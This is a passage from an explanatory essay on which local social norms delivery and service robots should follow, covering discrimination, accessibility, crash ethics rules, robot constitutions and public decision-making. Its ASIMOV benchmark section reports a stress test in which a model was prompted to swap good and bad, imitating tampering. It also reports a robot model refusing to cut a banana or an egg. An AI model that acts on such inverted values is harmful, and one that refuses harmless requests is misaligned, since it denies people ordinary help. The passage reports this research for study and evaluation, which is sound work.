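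The weights *a* and *b* still determine how much discomfort a faster delivery can justify. Gao and colleagues recommend treating physical safety as a separate limit that the robot must always stay within. Otherwise, a large enough task reward could outweigh the risk of a collision.

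## Which local norms a robot should follow and who decides

An engineer who designs a reward to vary the side on which a robot passes people by place, and the distance it keeps by person, is assuming that robots should follow local practice. Robots often should, but some local norms are unfair, and others suit most people but disadvantage a few. An engineer who adopts these norms is therefore making a decision on behalf of everyone the robot meets.

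### Reasons to follow local norms

A robot that follows local norms is predictable, which helps even people who dislike those norms. Francis and colleagues list following social norms as one of their eight principles for social navigation because it helps prevent conflicts over space.

Following local norms also makes a robot more comfortable to be near. Francis and colleagues describe comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress, which a robot can cause by coming too close. The distances people usually keep in a place are a reasonable first guess at how close a robot can come without annoying them, although individuals vary a lot.

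There is also a moral argument for following local norms. People on a public pavement did not ask for a robot, and a company that makes them adapt to its home country's manners is imposing on them. Hurtado and colleagues argue that a robot should benefit everyone equally, and warn that one designed for and tested in a single region may be biased when it is used in another.

These reasons support some norms more than others. Predictability is a strong reason for a robot to keep left in the Osaka passage, but a weak reason for it to let managers through a door before cleaners, because people would soon learn what to expect if it gave way to whoever arrived first instead.

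"Local" can also refer to a setting much smaller than a country. Francis and colleagues' last principle is that a robot should behave properly in its current context, which includes culture, people's differing abilities, the shape and use of the space, the task, and whether people are alone or in a group. A robot might drive more slowly in a daycare centre than in an office with the same layout. These considerations can conflict, for example when local pedestrians like robots to pass briskly but one of them has poor balance. Francis and colleagues do not rank them, but ask researchers to describe the intended context in enough detail for others to judge whether a result applies elsewhere. *SocRATES* (2024), which presents a system for testing social navigation, notes that most evaluations cover safety and comfort but often overlook context.

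### Norms that rank people

In some places, people give way to one another according to gender or social rank, and a robot that imitated them would do the same. Hurtado and colleagues argue that imitation cannot guarantee fair behaviour, because the people a robot learns from may discriminate. Researchers can add to the problem. Hurtado and colleagues describe a team that included no women when it tested its robot's routes in a corridor, citing earlier work on gender differences in spatial problem-solving.

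*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) surveyed people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Their nearly 40 million decisions show how much such rankings vary. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, but the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Taiwan. People in countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing those of high social status. A car that followed each country's results would therefore give people of high social status the most extra protection in the most unequal countries. The participants were volunteers, disproportionately young men, so the results do not represent whole populations.

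Germany rejected this approach before the results came out. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental condition, when an accident is unavoidable. It allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving also bans weighing personal features when a car cannot avoid endangering someone's life.

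Someone who favours local norms could object that the rule against ranking people overrides what most people want, and Awad and colleagues point out that it conflicts with the widespread preference for sparing the young. The reply is that the rule gives people little protection if it depends on the majority's approval. This is convincing for crashes, where the ranking decides who dies, and also for everyday cases such as who goes through a door first.

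The rule would be harmful if a developer applied it to every movement a robot makes, because a robot that leaves more room for someone with a walking stick is also responding to a physical feature. Needing more time or space, unlike high status, is a fair reason to treat someone differently.

Norms about distance between men and women are harder to classify. Hurtado and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a robot to choose its distance by gender. But some people may want more room for religious reasons, and refusing them would be disrespectful. A robot can satisfy both concerns by giving more room to anyone who asks for it, without using gender to guess who wants it.

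### When the majority's habit burdens others

A norm can harm people even if nobody intends to rank anyone. Most pedestrians would consider it polite for a robot to stop and wait, but where it stops matters. In 2019, a delivery robot in Pittsburgh stopped on a kerb ramp that Emily Ackerman needed to get out of the road. Someone on foot could have stepped over the kerb, but Ackerman uses a wheelchair. In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), she described being stuck in the street when the lights were about to change.

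Keeping right can cause similar trouble. Some blind people find their way along a corridor by following the wall with a cane. If a blind person has the wall on their left, an oncoming robot that keeps right will meet them head-on. The blind person can't see which way the robot is about to move, so the robot should move aside.

These exceptions are often part of the local norm, because considerate people already make them, but a robot may not learn them. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the encounters in a dataset, a model that handles all of those encounters badly can still be right 99% of the time. Developers therefore need to test these encounters separately and treat a blocked kerb ramp as a fault rather than a small loss of points.

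### Guessing culture from appearance

A robot might try to suit everyone by guessing where each person comes from. This would stereotype people, and it would often fail even with an accurate model. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people in the Osaka passage are visitors from places where pedestrians keep right, and a VLM judging by appearance classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would identify 45 visitors but mistake 95 locals for visitors. About two-thirds of the people it treated as visitors would be locals, and the robot would move to the wrong side for them.

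Many of the real visitors would keep left anyway, because they could see everyone else doing so. When choosing which side to pass on, a robot should therefore follow the norm of the place and ignore what people look like. When choosing how much distance to keep, it can watch whether someone steps back, which is better evidence of how much space they want than their clothes or skin colour.

### Four positions

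*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for an AI system to handle differences in values. It can present the range of reasonable answers, take on a particular perspective when asked, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population would. A chatbot can do any of these, but a robot can't pass on both sides of someone, and choosing sides in the same proportions as the population leads to more awkward encounters than always following the majority. Taking on a particular perspective is the most practical option for a robot, but it doesn't settle who chooses that perspective.

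There are four main positions on this. The table shows what each would imply for a delivery robot.

| Position | Passing side | Distance | Custom of giving way to men | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One universal standard | Same everywhere | Same everywhere | Not followed | Standards body or developer |
| Local norms above a safety floor | Local side | Local distance, with a fixed minimum | Not followed if the floor includes equal treatment | Developer and the organisation using the robot |
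| Adaptation to the individual | Whichever side the person seems to choose | Whatever the person asks for or shows | Followed only for people who want it | Each person |
| Decision by the affected public | Side the public chooses | Distance the public chooses | Depends on the vote and on legal rights | Residents and other people affected |

The German commission took the universal position on crashes, since its rule protects everyone equally. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined a broader standard in his three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. Researchers at Anthropic have proposed a shorter principle for chatbots, that they should do what is best for humanity.

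A single standard is easier to inspect, and it stops companies from lowering their standards where local rules are weak. But general principles do not specify which side a robot should pass on, and precise ones can fail in practice. Marpally and colleagues note that a robot that keeps a fixed minimum distance from everyone may work well in a quiet space but come to a standstill in a crowd.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

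The main recent proposal for combining shared minimum rules with local norms comes from Google DeepMind. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues argue in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) that no single set of rules suits every environment. They propose robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that an engineer adds to a model's prompt. Rules that people in all places and cultures strongly support would form a shared base, and each organisation would adapt the rest.

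They generated the rules automatically, in four steps:

1. They took pictures of ordinary home and office scenes from an existing robotics dataset. A VLM suggested a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a chainsaw to a dining table, and an image generator made the change.
2. The VLM invented roles for a robot in the new scene, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each. It also wrote rules against the undesirable ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.
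3. A program assembled a constitution from these rules. It added a rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and it created no ethical conflict.
4. A language model looked for a situation in which a rule would give a bad result and amended the rule to cover it, then repeated the process. For instance, Asimov's ban on injuring people could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law tells it to minimise harm instead.

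The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can use such rules. It contains scenes, injury scenarios based on reports from about 100 American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. The model receives a situation and an instruction, and judges whether the instruction violates the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues compared these judgments with 1,140 human labels of what was undesirable. For the generated scenes, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed the labels, people checked them and could correct them, and a vote settled the final answer.

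Each test was run twice. To imitate a model that had been tampered with, the second prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels.

| Constitution | Normal prompt | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
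| Do what most humans would do | 85.0% | 66.8% | 75.9% |
| Do what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues' headline result is the 84.3% average for the constitution in the last row, one of the longest they tested. Under the normal prompt, which is closer to everyday use, that constitution scored only about four percentage points higher than no constitution. Part of that gain could come from the wording of the question, since a model without a constitution was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it broke a rule.

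A short constitution telling the model to do what a good person would do worked about as well under the normal prompt as 128 detailed rules. But it does not describe a good person, so the model has to rely on its pretraining. An engineer who used it in the corridor would still have no way of telling whose idea of goodness determined the score.

Detailed rules reveal more but take longer to review. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before use. The best one is about 298,000 characters long, or roughly 50,000 words, and few hospital managers would check a document of that length. Another constitution, which averaged 82.3%, is much easier to review because it has only 32 rules and about 12,500 characters.

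In a live test, a model with a generated constitution rejected cutting a banana because it was fragile, which was plainly a mistake. It also rejected cutting an egg, because one of its rules was to avoid harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues do not count the egg response as an error, since people disagree about using animals for food. They conclude that people should amend constitutions to reflect the values of the group the robot serves.

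The benchmark does not show whether this local tailoring works. Sermanet and colleagues considered collecting labels from many places and groups outside their study's scope. Their simpler generated constitutions also contain little about movement. One with 32 rules requires the robot to avoid causing people harm or distress, but does not specify which side to pass people on or how much distance to keep.

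Later work in the same line of research has concentrated on minimum safety requirements. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which tests physical safety, and finds that models perform differently on text than on other kinds of input. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which a robot reasons about safety before acting, while separate low-level systems prevent collisions. The low-level systems are important because they work even if the model has misunderstood a rule or a local custom.

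Widespread agreement is not enough to determine what belongs in the floor. Suppose 95% of people in most regions support banning robots from deciding whom to give way to by gender, but only 40% do in a region with a tenth of the population. A pooled vote would show 89.5% support for the ban. If the floor requires strong support in every region, as Sermanet and colleagues suggest, the ban fails, and women in the region that rejects it lose the protection they most need. Equal treatment therefore has to rest on rights, as it does in the German rule, not on a survey.

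### Asking or observing the individual

A robot that adapts to individuals avoids relying on national averages or stereotypes. Hurtado and colleagues argue that a robot should be flexible enough to adjust to particular users. This works best in a home or care home, where the robot meets the same people every day. CARESSES, for example, started with a cultural profile that each resident's answers could override.

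Asking people how much space they want works less well with strangers. If a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second detects someone 4 metres away walking towards it at 1.3 metres per second, they will meet in about 2.2 seconds, which is too little time to ask. The robot needs a default, and it can then respond if the person slows down or moves aside.

Even a clear request may have little effect. Han and colleagues found that VLMs used in robotics usually failed to follow an instruction to prioritise a value that conflicted with their default. Observation also raises privacy concerns, because the robot has to record how people behave. Han and colleagues cite research showing that these concerns affect people's willingness to interact with household robots. A robot could reduce this problem by immediately deleting its records of passers-by and storing preferences only for people who agree.

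Letting each person choose also doesn't work when the robot's behaviour affects several people. A resident may want the robot to come close and talk loudly, while the person in the next bed wants quiet.

### Decisions by the affected public

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions, to help decide whose judgments to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The public for a robot is easier to define than the public for a chatbot, because most of the people in it share a building or a street with the robot.

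Sermanet and colleagues also support voting, provided the voters represent the people the robot will serve. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a related project that tests models on dilemmas from science fiction, instead calls for more judgments from leaders and philosophers. Experts may notice consequences that others miss, but they don't necessarily know what it is like to meet a robot in a narrow corridor. Familiarity with robots can also make people too lenient. Researchers at the symposium behind Francis and colleagues' guidelines reported that the staff who managed the robots tolerated the most errors, followed by roboticists and then people unfamiliar with robots.

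When the public decides, the majority may outvote the people most at risk. Toronto's Accessibility Advisory Committee is one way to reduce that danger. In December 2021, the city council adopted the committee's proposal to ban automated delivery robots from pavements and bicycle lanes, pending a provincial pilot programme. The committee had warned that the robots could endanger people with limited mobility or poor sight, older people and children. The AODA Alliance, an Ontario disability rights group led by the blind lawyer David Lepofsky, had also campaigned against them.

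Disabled people are a minority of Toronto's residents and could have lost a simple vote on whether delivery robots were convenient. The committee gave them a formal way to raise the issue before the council decided. But the ban also had a drawback for some disabled people, who find it hard to go shopping and might have benefited from robot deliveries. A city could reduce this drawback by allowing small trials on wide pavements. Disabled residents would help set the conditions and could stop a trial that went badly.
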